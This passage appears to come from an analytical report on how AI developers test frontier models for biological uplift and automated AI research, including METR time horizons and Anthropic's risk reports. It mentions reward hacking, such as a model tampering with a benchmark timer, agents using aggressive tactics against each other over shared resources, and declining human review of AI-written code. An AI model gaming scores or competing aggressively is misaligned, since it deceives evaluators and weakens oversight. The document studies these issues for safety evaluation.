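| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists, 50 students | GPT-4; experts had a research version | Written answers | Small gains, not significant |
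| Anthropic, 2025 | Groups of 8–10 | Claude Opus 4, safeguards removed | Acquisition plans | About 2.5 times the marks |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Leading models of mid-2025, classifiers off | Laboratory work | 5.2% finished, against 6.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Leading models of mid-2025, safeguards on | Computer-based problems | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | 28 biologists with PhDs | Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview; Mythos safeguards removed | Written protocols | Better protocols, none complete |
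| Anthropic, June 2026 | 10 chemists with PhDs | Claude Mythos 5, safeguards removed | Chemical plans | Significant uplift |

The most important difference is probably between writing and physical work. Hong and Zhang tested models from roughly the same months on people with little biology experience and got very different results. A model can supply most of a written answer, but it cannot hold a pipette, and it can detect unhealthy cells only if someone shows it a picture. Anthropic similarly warns that even a perfect protocol would leave a significant gap between plan and execution.

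Physical skill explains only part of the results. Active Site's participants did fairly well at growing cells, which depends heavily on technique, and AI may have helped them. They struggled more with assembling DNA, where the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. The AI group ordered materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to order the right ones.

Safeguards have a less consistent effect. RAND's participants had trouble with refusals, which may have hidden some uplift, but about 90% of Zhang's participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed with safeguards on. Removing safeguards, as Anthropic usually does, is still safer when testing a capability threshold.

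People also vary in how well they use AI. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photos of their work. More practice might have helped, but people who used AI more were not significantly more successful at growing cells. Subject knowledge also seems to matter, since users in Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 who knew enough to challenge the model caught more of its errors. Novices, who may have the most to learn from a model, may therefore also be the least able to notice when it is wrong.

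### Whether results from 2025 apply to late 2026

Active Site's participants used models that are now more than a year old. The newest, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available on days 28 and 35 of the 39-day trial, so participants did most of their work with older ones. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst the most advanced models could do.

The findings that depend on people's manual skill and persistence should stay valid longest. The internet group's low success rate also remains useful as a measure of how hard the work is without AI.

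Results that depended on the models' mistakes are much less likely to hold. Hong and colleagues note that newer specialised biology tools already make fewer errors when analysing sequences. Newer general models also score higher on written virology tests. In Anthropic's protocol trial, the group using Mythos Preview made about a third fewer critical errors than the group using Opus 4.6. If novices failed in 2025 because of mistakes like these, a similar trial today could have a very different result.

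So the null result is weak evidence that late-2026 models give novices little help in the laboratory, and it gets weaker with each new generation. We also can't assume that the large gains on written tasks now extend to laboratory work. Repeating the trial with current models would test this directly. If AI now raised the success rate from 6.6% to 20%, a trial the size of Active Site's would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

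Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. This is only a judgement, but it makes sense that the risk would rise by less than laboratory success, because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to avoid detection.

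### How attackers differ from volunteers

Active Site's volunteers received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the study. They worked alone, could not do homework, and stopped after eight weeks. An attacker might work for years, join a group or hire someone with training. If someone has a 5% chance of success in each eight-week period, and the periods are independent, the chance of at least one success in six periods is about 26% (1 − 0.95^6). At 10% per period, it is about 47%. These figures are only illustrations, because some people would learn as they went and others would never succeed. But they show how a short trial can underestimate a persistent attacker's chance of success.

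The volunteers also had advantages that an attacker would lack. Active Site gave them a working, stocked laboratory, and they did not have to hide their work. They practised the parts of the process as separate tasks and did not have to combine them into one project. The trial could therefore overestimate how many novices would succeed in reality. It could also miss some ways that AI helps, such as planning purchases or setting up equipment.

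The average result may not be the one that matters, because attackers are likely to be few and a model that does nothing for most people could still be dangerous if it greatly helps the most capable or determined ones. Hong and colleagues looked for groups that benefited more from AI, such as people with more biology experience, and found none. But they could test this only on the cell-growing task, because too few people completed the harder ones.

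Trials with experts would fill part of this gap, but they would be harder to run because skilled biologists are expensive to recruit and may succeed at simple tasks without AI. A stand-in task difficult enough to challenge them could be closer to work that is itself dangerous. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends that researchers start piloting such studies now.

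### Trials take longer than releases

Active Site finished its laboratory work in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. By then Anthropic had assessed Opus 4.6, a newer model than any in the trial. A company that waited for such a trial before each release would delay each model by months, and its competitors might not wait.

GovAI therefore suggests running long trials separately from individual releases, ideally every six months, and using them to check whether quicker tests predict what people can do. For example, if novices did better in the laboratory with models that scored higher on a troubleshooting test, developers would have more reason to rely on that test. Showing this would take several trials with different models, and people who can run them well are in shorter supply than money.

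In the meantime, a company can use small planning trials before release, as Anthropic does, and treat a large effect as a reason for caution. It should also build safeguards before a laboratory trial shows it needs them. If a trial takes eight months from the first session to publication and finds a large effect, people may already have been using the model, or a stronger one, for most of that time.

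## Testing models on AI research tasks

A company can test for the automated-research thresholds by asking a model to do real AI research and seeing how far it gets, so these tests don't need a harmless stand-in. Most take hours or days instead of months. Their main weakness is that they favour the parts of research that a computer can score.

### What a research task looks like

Evaluators give the model a goal, such as making a training program run faster or reproducing the results of a published paper. The model works as an agent on a computer with starting code, programming tools and often some AI chips. It has a limit on time or cost, and a program scores the result. Human experts attempt the same task under similar conditions to provide a baseline.

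Suppose a training program takes 10 minutes to run. An expert given a working day gets it down to 4 minutes, and a model gets it down to 5. On a scale where the original program scores 0 and the expert's version scores 1, the model's version scores (10 − 5) / (10 − 4) ≈ 0.83.

Automatic scoring is consistent and takes little human effort, but a model can sometimes raise its score without doing the task, for instance by tampering with the timer. Evaluators call this reward hacking. METR uses AI models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them.

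### The first benchmarks

Wijk and colleagues at METR published RE-Bench in November 2024. It has seven research engineering tasks, and 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at them. When both had a total of two hours per task, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents tried ideas much faster than the experts did but gained less from extra time.

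OpenAI had released MLE-bench a month earlier. It consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to build the most accurate models. The original leaderboards serve as the human baseline. OpenAI's best agent, which used the o1-preview model, reached at least bronze-medal level in 16.9% of the competitions. By early 2026 the best agents did so in more than 50%.

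PaperBench, which OpenAI published in April 2025, tests whether an agent can reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The papers' authors helped write the rubrics, which contain 8,316 separate items, and a model grades the attempts. The best agent scored 21%. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for machine-learning PhDs scored 41% after 48 hours of work, compared with 27% for OpenAI's o1 model.

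RE-Bench has also become much easier for models. In its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5, Google said the model's best runs scored between 50% and 125% of the best human solutions. Google still considered the model below its alert threshold because it thought dangerous automation would require doing longer tasks than these. The strongest models of late 2026 can do about half of software tasks that take a person a week, so eight-hour tasks like those in RE-Bench can no longer show that a new model is far from the threshold.

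Several newer benchmarks are designed to be closer to real research. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) extends paper reproduction to other disciplines, *Into the Unknown* (2026) uses open research problems, and *ARE-bench* (2026) tests agents in real researchers' sessions and workspaces.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

Scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare, and it is hard to tell from a score of 21% on PaperBench what a model could do for a company. METR proposed a more intuitive measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, at which a model has a 50% success rate.

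According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt each task. It averages the times of those who succeed, and uses expert estimates for some tasks without reliable times. The model then attempts each task six times. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.

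Suppose a model succeeds at 94% of tasks that take people 15 minutes, 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The following curve fits these results, where *t* is the human time in hours and *p* is the chance of success:

p = 1 / (1 + t/4)

At four hours, *p* is 1 / (1 + 1) = 50%, so the model's 50% horizon is four hours, even though the test included no four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is only one hour. (In METR's curves, the steepness also varies between models.)

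Models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a four-hour horizon does not mean that the model works unattended for four hours. It also does not mean that a model can do half of what an experienced employee does in four hours, because METR's human testers were new to each project and probably took longer than someone who already knew the code.

A second attempt won't necessarily fix half of a model's failures on tasks where it has a 50% chance of success. METR looked at GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks of roughly that length. The model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third, so repeated attempts could help only with the rest.

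### The latest estimates

METR's 2025 paper estimated a horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Progress has since been faster. In January 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. A few weeks later, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already looked much too conservative.

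In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete is doubling every 3.6 months.

The estimates for the strongest models are rough. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that the test set had few very long tasks, and that the human times for those were more often guesses. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

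For example, if a model succeeds at 90% of four-hour tasks and 80% of 16-hour tasks, the fitted curve falls to 50% at about 170 hours, far beyond the data. If the model had succeeded at 70% of the 16-hour tasks instead, the horizon would be about 38 hours. With only ten 16-hour tasks, one more failure would cause that drop.

METR has also found that its own choices affect the results. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. In March, METR (2026) suggested that correcting for errors in the human times might lower the strongest models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

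The November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, which should help with the shortage of hard tasks. But measuring how long people take on week-long tasks is expensive, and the results still apply mainly to software and research. An earlier comparison by METR (2026) found that horizons were similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight.

The trend is much more certain than any one estimate. A factor-of-two error in GPT-6 Astra's time horizon would equal less than four months of progress at the current rate.

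### Tests inside the companies

Anthropic used its own research tasks to help rule out that a model had reached a capability threshold. The table shows how Claude Mythos 5 did in June 2026 on the five tasks Anthropic still reported. Anthropic estimated how long a person would need to reach each pass mark.

| Task | Pass mark | Human effort | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up code for AI chips | 300 times faster | 40 hours | 431 times |
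| Forecasting from past data (lower error is better) | Below 5.3 | 40 hours | 4.51 |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 4–8 hours | 70 times |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot | Above 12 | 4 hours | 29.5 |
| Writing a compiler for a new language | 90% of hard tests | 40 hours | 85% |

Mythos 5 passed every task except the compiler. Its seemingly large margins do not measure how many hours of human work the model can replace. On the first task, a person needs about 8 hours to make the code 200 times faster and 40 hours to make it 300 times faster, so five times the hours gives only 1.5 times the speed.

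Anthropic also found a bug in the language-model task that made the speed of the result depend partly on which processor the test ran on. When the company fixed this and repeated the test, Mythos Preview's speedup rose from 42 to 61 times, and Claude Opus 4.7's rose from 35 to 51 times. This kind of error is a serious problem for a rule-out test because it makes models look less capable than they are.

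Claude Opus 4.8 scored 33, well below the older Opus 4.7. It usually stopped after one round of further improvements, but its best attempts came close to those of Opus 4.7. A company that looked only at the average could have underestimated the model's ability because it tended to stop early.

Most of Anthropic's research tests had saturated by its February 2026 risk report, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, and the company relied heavily on a staff survey instead. METR said the report's evidence was inadequate to show that the risk was very low. METR still agreed with that conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. In August, Anthropic reported that its most concrete task tests were saturated and that this had reduced its confidence. It did not run them for Claude Mythos 5.1, which it released in September.

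The company now uses CoBench, a test that is closer to its staff's daily work. The model gets a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs, messages and documents from a past date, and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Another model compares its answer with the real cause, which is not in the snapshot. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that. It also scored slightly below Claude Opus 5, although staff found it somewhat more useful, perhaps because its investigations were shorter.

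CoBench can rule out full replacement of researchers but cannot confirm it, because someone has already noticed each problem and decided it is worth investigating. A model could do very well without being able to decide what to work on.

OpenAI has used a similar test, based on 20 research and engineering problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day. In 2025 it reported that GPT-5 could solve almost none of them. More recently, OpenAI and Google have published estimates of the length of tasks their models can complete in real use inside the companies. These figures are much lower than METR-style estimates. Naam (2026) calculated in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap at 80% success is 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google.

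Those ratios probably exaggerate the disagreement, because Naam's METR-style figures are extrapolations from a general index of model ability, not METR's own measurements. Real work is also messier than a benchmark, and METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when scoring is automatic. But a gap this large means a company shouldn't treat a week-long horizon as a week of its researchers' work.

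### What the tests leave out

A benchmark task has a set goal and a way to measure success, but researchers spend much of their time working without either. They have to choose a problem, decide which experiment would be informative, and work out whether a surprising result is a discovery or a mistake.

METR tried to test some of this on Mythos 5.1. The model did particularly well on a limited-budget version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It did worse than experts at open-ended research with a written report and at evaluating conceptual arguments. METR suspected that the model's training might have been aimed at tasks like the speedrun, in which case the high score would be weaker evidence of its general research ability.

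METR ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on Mythos 5 and could not find an upper limit on the model's capabilities. In a more open-ended task, however, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. METR judged that neither model could fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

Its November update included another test of judgement, in which models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

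Errors also have more time to accumulate in long projects. If a project has five independent stages of a week each, and a model has a 50% chance of completing each one with nobody correcting its mistakes, it will complete the whole project about 3% of the time (0.5^5). A researcher who checked each stage could make success much more likely by catching failures early, but the research would then not be fully automated.

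Most of these tasks also involve a single agent, whereas a company's researchers share code, chips and priorities. A model could therefore pass every single-agent test and still need people to coordinate many copies of it. Anthropic observed coordination problems with Mythos 5. In one session, the model overwrote a change that another copy had made to the same code. In another case, several agents working on mathematics problems used aggressive tactics against each other when they had to share resources.

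### Testing ideas and judging them

In August 2026, AI agents did better than experienced researchers at one kind of alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave the agents ten problems that existing benchmarks can measure, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed training methods and data, tested them on small open models, and tried to improve safety scores without reducing general ability.

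The agents found methods that worked for all ten problems, and their best methods beat ideas from experienced researchers. For deception, Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for the human researchers. The methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had not seen and on models more than four times larger, so the agents had not simply learned to exploit one test.

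Earlier in 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reported a similar result, in which agents outperformed people at finding ways to train a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. In both studies people chose the problem, and the agents could repeatedly test their ideas against a score.

Models do worse when they have to judge ideas without testing them. In another part of METR's November update, models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reported. Mythos 5.1 is also weak at evaluating conceptual arguments. Both results are only indirect evidence about research judgement, because scoring arguments is different from choosing research projects.

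An agent that can test many ideas may succeed even if it is bad at choosing which ones to try. Suppose one idea in 20 works. An agent that tries 100 will almost certainly find at least one that does. But if each test needs a large training run and the company can afford only two, an agent that picks at random has about a 10% chance of success (1 − 0.95²). A researcher whose choices work one time in four has about a 44% chance (1 − 0.75²).

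The extent to which poor judgement limits automated research therefore depends on how much of the work provides fast feedback using few resources. METR tentatively thinks that in a significant part of AI research, feedback is sparser and takes more resources to get than in most tests. If so, models with weak judgement are unlikely to meet Anthropic's substitution condition, which requires them to replace all of its research staff. They could still meet its acceleration condition if people chose the problems and agents did most of the remaining work fast enough.

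## Observing AI research inside the companies

If people choose the problems and AI agents do most of the remaining work, a company can observe its own research to learn how fast they make progress together. Developers turned to this kind of evidence partly because their models had become too capable for the task tests to measure. This evidence is also closer to what the thresholds describe, since Anthropic's acceleration condition, OpenAI's lagging indicator and Google's acceleration level all concern how fast a real company makes progress. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks may not reflect how much research AI automates in practice. Benchmarks also don't show whether safety research is speeding up as much as other AI research.

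Google trusts evidence from its own research because it doubts that anyone will put much more effort into AI research than it does. If its researchers have used a model for months and work only slightly faster, another company probably could not use the same model to do research ten times faster.

The argument is good for a model that staff have used for a while. It is weaker for a new one, because people need time to learn what a model can do and to reorganise their work around it. A company with more chips per researcher might also gain more than Google from the same model, because its researchers would spend less time waiting for experiments. Google uses this evidence to supplement task tests.

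### The Opus 4.6 survey

The easiest way to find out whether AI is speeding up research is to ask the researchers. In February 2026 Anthropic relied mainly on their answers to decide that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher.

Anthropic's task tests could no longer show that the model fell short of an entry-level researcher. The model scored at or near the maximum on most of one set of machine-learning tasks. On another set, made up of scaled-down versions of projects that Anthropic's researchers had worked on, it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 at which Anthropic could no longer use the test to rule out a match. The main evidence against a match in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) was therefore a survey of 16 technical staff.

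The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6, given better tools and supporting software, had a better than even chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 staff thought it did. Staff said the model could not manage itself through a week of ambiguous work and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities. They estimated that it made them between 30% and 700% more productive, with a median of 100%. Some of their experience was with earlier versions of the model.

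Five of the 16 initially chose an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, examined the survey and found that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, explaining to METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

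One missing answer hardly changes the result, but some of the other problems could have. The lowest option on the form was "<50% chance", so the published result would have been the same whether all 15 thought the chance was 1% or 40%, and a 40% chance does not rule something out. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

The wording may also have pushed people towards reassuring answers. Staff read in the form's opening line that the survey was a main input to the threshold decision, and a heading over the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic then followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. Even if those conversations were fair, they could correct only answers that overstated the risk, because nobody asked the other 11 whether they had been too dismissive. METR saw summaries of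 the conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

METR's more basic objection was that the survey addressed the wrong danger, or at least only part of it. A model that wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results could speed up progress enormously without replacing the researchers, who would still choose the direction.

METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had only had the published evidence. It accepted that the risk was very low partly because of its own tests, and partly because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a scientific field. Anthropic had also privately shown METR examples of the model's mistakes, which helped somewhat.

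Anthropic was probably right about Opus 4.6, but the survey was not a reliable way to catch an error. The months of public use that did much to persuade METR came after the release. METR's review was also not fully independent, because Anthropic had the right to veto its publication, though Anthropic removed nothing.

### How wrong developers can be about their own speed

METR distrusts self-reported productivity because of an experiment it ran in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI.

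Before starting, the developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had saved them 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

So a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, and the developers believed it had taken about 80. The true time was about 1.49 times what they believed (119 / 80). If Anthropic's staff made the same error, someone who reported a doubling of productivity would think a 100-minute task now took 50 minutes. It would really take about 74, so the true gain would be about 34%.

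Anthropic's staff may not have made an error that large, since they were using a much stronger model for different work. But the survey's median estimate could evidently be far off, and surveying more people would not fix an error that most of them share.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time when they could use AI (95% confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more). New recruits took an estimated 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). The first trial's result is therefore a poor guide to how much AI helps programmers now.

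METR also thought the new figures probably understated the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Those are likely to be the tasks where AI helps most.

AI companies would have the same difficulty running such a trial on their own staff. The more researchers depend on AI, the harder it is to find anyone willing to be in the comparison group. Researchers who have reorganised a project around AI agents may also be slower without them than they were before agents existed.

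### Counting code

Companies can measure how much of their code AI writes without relying on anyone's opinion. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. Infobae (2026) reported in October that the figure had passed 90% in September, according to the company's securities filing.

A high share of AI-written code shows that staff rely on AI, but not that they get more done. Suppose an engineer wrote 100 lines a day in 2024. She might now write 10 while Claude writes 90, or she might still write 100 while Claude writes 900. Claude's share is 90% either way, but total output is unchanged in the first case and ten times higher in the second. The share also has little room left to rise, so it will soon be useless for distinguishing one model from the next.

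The amount of code per engineer at least measures output. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that it was 8 times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Infobae reported a figure of more than 45 times for the third quarter.

By these numbers, the amount of code per engineer grew more than fivefold in a single quarter (45 / 8 ≈ 5.6), but in August, halfway through that quarter, Anthropic did not believe that AI had even doubled the speed of its research. Much of the extra code is probably work that nobody would have bothered to do when it took a person an afternoon, such as one-off tools, additional tests and several versions of the same experiment. Some of it is useful, but 45 times as much code does not lead to 45 times as many discoveries.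 OpenAI's figure of three days of agent work for each researcher's day also measures the amount of work done rather than the number of discoveries.

Code counts may be more useful for measuring how much people can still check. An engineer who contributes 45 times as much code cannot read it as carefully as before. Anthropic uses Claude Opus 4.8 to review proposed code changes, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, infers that people no longer do most of this reviewing. Chan and colleagues want companies to track whether their oversight keeps pace as AI research accelerates. A company could do this by reporting what fraction of its code a person has read, alongside how much AI wrote.

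### How much research AI leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its AI research and development Claude leads, as reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). The estimated share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it.

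This measure is closer to the substitution condition than a count of code is, because a model must be able to lead projects as well as write code to replace a research staff. The increase from under 1% to 26% in six months is large enough that it probably reflects a real change, even if the ratings are rough.

The 26% is harder to interpret, partly because it depends on how the company divides up its work. If Claude led 26 projects that took a day each and people led 74 that took ten days each, Claude would lead 26% of the projects but only about 3% of the working time (26 / 766 days). Weighting projects by importance could give yet another share. The models doing the rating could also share a bias in favour of work like their own, and a new version might rate the same project differently. Anthropic could check for this by having researchers rate a random sample of projects without seeing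 the models' ratings.

The measure also cannot show how fast the work went. Claude might lead a quarter of the research because it does that work better, or because staff give it low-priority projects that would otherwise have waited.

### The slope of capability scores

Anthropic's acceleration condition concerns how fast AI capabilities improve. Readers could have taken the earlier wording to mean the productivity of researchers, so Anthropic clarified it in April 2026. The most direct test is therefore to plot the capability of each new model over time and see whether the line is getting steeper.

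To draw such a line, a company has to put many benchmarks on one scale, because models eventually score near the maximum on any single test. Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into a single number. In the February risk report, it also compared models by estimating how much more training compute the older model would have needed to match the newer one. It estimated, with low confidence, that exponential progress had been fairly steady for about a year.

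Small errors in Anthropic's index matter because, on Mowshowitz's reading, 1.5 points is about a month of progress. Suppose any model's score can be off by 1.5 points in either direction. Two models released two months apart should differ by 3 points, but they will appear equal if the first score is 1.5 points too high and the second 1.5 points too low. If the errors are reversed, the gap will be 6 points and progress will seem twice as fast as it was.

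Errors of this size matter less over longer periods. After six months, the measured gain would be between 6 and 12 points at the normal rate and between 15 and 21 at double that rate, so a company could tell the two rates apart. But if progress had doubled, the company would already have made a year's normal progress by then, so the capability trend would have given it little warning.

### What Anthropic reported in August

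Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers its models as of 15 July, including Model 2, which staff used heavily for coding, research and generating data. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2. Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* quotes Anthropic describing a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though a smaller jump than the one from Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview.

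Anthropic concluded that neither of its two conditions held. It judged that its models could not substitute for its whole research staff, especially the senior members. On CoBench, which tests the diagnosis of past engineering problems, Model 2 scored 62.8%, a large improvement on Mythos 5's 50.3% but well short of the 85% that Anthropic associates with full replacement. However, Mowshowitz noticed that a substantial number of engineers now thought AI might fully replace junior staff within several months. Those answers alone would have made it hard to rule out a crossing of the entry-level threshold that Anthropic dropped in February.

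Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). SiliconANGLE reported that the company was less confident in its assessment than before. Recent Opus models were on the capability index's existing trend line and the Mythos models were several months ahead of it, but Anthropic did not think AI had caused that jump.

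Anthropic also looked in less depth at other fields where fast progress could be dangerous. One interviewee estimated that AI had sped up robotics research by 10%. In biotechnology, language models had little effect on development times because physical work still limited the pace. A single interview is weak evidence about a whole field, but the slowness of physical experiments is a good reason to expect AI research to accelerate first.

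Anthropic describes a doubled rate of progress as a potential early warning. It is most worried about self-reinforcing growth equivalent to a thousandfold to ten-billionfold increase in computing power within a year. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain, as in the earlier example, a thousandfold gain is only about three times the normal rate (log 1,000 / log 9 ≈ 3.1), and a ten-billionfold gain is about ten times the normal rate. A company that reacted when the rate doubled might therefore have little time before progress reached the lower end of that range.

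### How critics read the report

Mowshowitz agreed that Claude could not yet replace Anthropic's researchers. He found the other half of the assessment harder to accept, because he could not reconcile how much AI now does with a trend line that showed so little acceleration. He considered the explanation that further progress is getting harder, which would hide some of AI's contribution, but thought this was a stretch.

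He also expected that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. Anthropic's stricter wording for acceleration had been in force for only a week on the date that the report covers. An assessment is easier to trust when the company sets the standard before collecting the evidence, though the timing does not show that Anthropic changed the wording to avoid a crossing.

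Anthropic gave METR a private version of its Risk Report and extensive internal data. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

This is a more serious disagreement than the one over Opus 4.6. Then, METR thought Anthropic had reached the right answer with poor evidence. This time METR had much better evidence and still could not say with confidence that Anthropic's answer was right. The disagreement also matters in practice, because Anthropic plans to have certain safeguards ready by the time its models reach the threshold, and Mowshowitz judged that the company was not close to finishing them all.

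Readers cannot settle the disagreement for themselves, because Anthropic redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could help rivals do the same. But it gives companies the most reason to withhold the best evidence about this threshold.

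Publishing the redacted evidence might not have produced agreement. METR reported that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it.

### Why it is hard to credit AI

To apply its acceleration condition, Anthropic must estimate how fast it would have progressed without significant help from AI. Growing AI companies hire more researchers, buy more chips and give everyone better AI tools in the same year, and they cannot repeat the year without the tools.

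Suppose a company's rate of progress rises by 60% in such a year. If the new staff and chips would have raised it by 40% without better AI, then AI added about 14% (1.6 / 1.4 ≈ 1.14). If they would have raised it by 10%, AI added about 45% (1.6 / 1.1 ≈ 1.45). The same trend line is consistent with both estimates, and staff could sincerely defend either.

The contributions of AI agents and extra chips also depend on each other. Agents are more useful when a company has spare chips, because they can run more experiments, and the chips are more useful when it has agents, because people alone could not think of enough experiments to use them all. If progress doubles only when a company has both, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

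Mythos Preview's gains were above the previous trend, and Anthropic attributed them to advances by its human researchers, according to hugobowne's summary of the system card. The researchers may well have had the important ideas, but they were also using Claude to write code and run experiments. Without it, they might have tested the same ideas months later.

A steady trend can also hide AI's contribution, as in the earlier example where AI made up for a shortage of chips. The same would happen if each advance took more work than the last. So even when a steady trend is good evidence that Anthropic's threshold has not been met, it can be very poor evidence of how much the company depends on AI.

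These ambiguities help explain why people can draw different conclusions from the same workplaces. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes some observers who see the start of a self-improvement loop and others who see ordinary tools in work that people still direct.

Companies could narrow down the explanations for their progress. METR recommended that Anthropic track algorithmic efficiency and its spending on different inputs to research. For example, if a company needed less computing power each quarter to train models to the same level of ability, it could at least distinguish the effect of better methods from that of more chips. It would still have to work out whether people or AI had found those methods.

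A company could also give a new model to randomly chosen teams a few weeks before the other teams. If the early teams pulled ahead, hiring and chip purchases would be unlikely to explain it. But this would measure only the new model's benefit over the previous one, and a few weeks is short for a research project. Teams also share code and results, so any discovery by the early group would soon help the others and make the model's benefit look smaller than it was.

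## Why a test before release can miss a capability

A company can learn how much a model speeds up its research only after staff have used it for a while, so it still needs tests to decide whether to release a new model. These tests can wrongly suggest that a model is below a capability threshold. The testers may be unlucky, use the model badly or stop it too early, and someone may make the model more capable after testing ends.

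### Bad luck and base rates

A model that fails a dangerous task in all 30 test attempts could still have a success rate of almost 10%. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − p)^30, which is 5% when *p* is about 9.5%. By the usual 95% standard, the test therefore rules out only rates above 9.5%. At that rate, someone who used the model for ten attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.905^10). Evaluators would need about 300 failures in a row to rule out success rates above 1%.

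This assumes that the attempts are independent. Thirty failures at one task are weak evidence about other tasks, because a model may fail one task every time and always succeed at another of similar length, as METR found with GPT-5.

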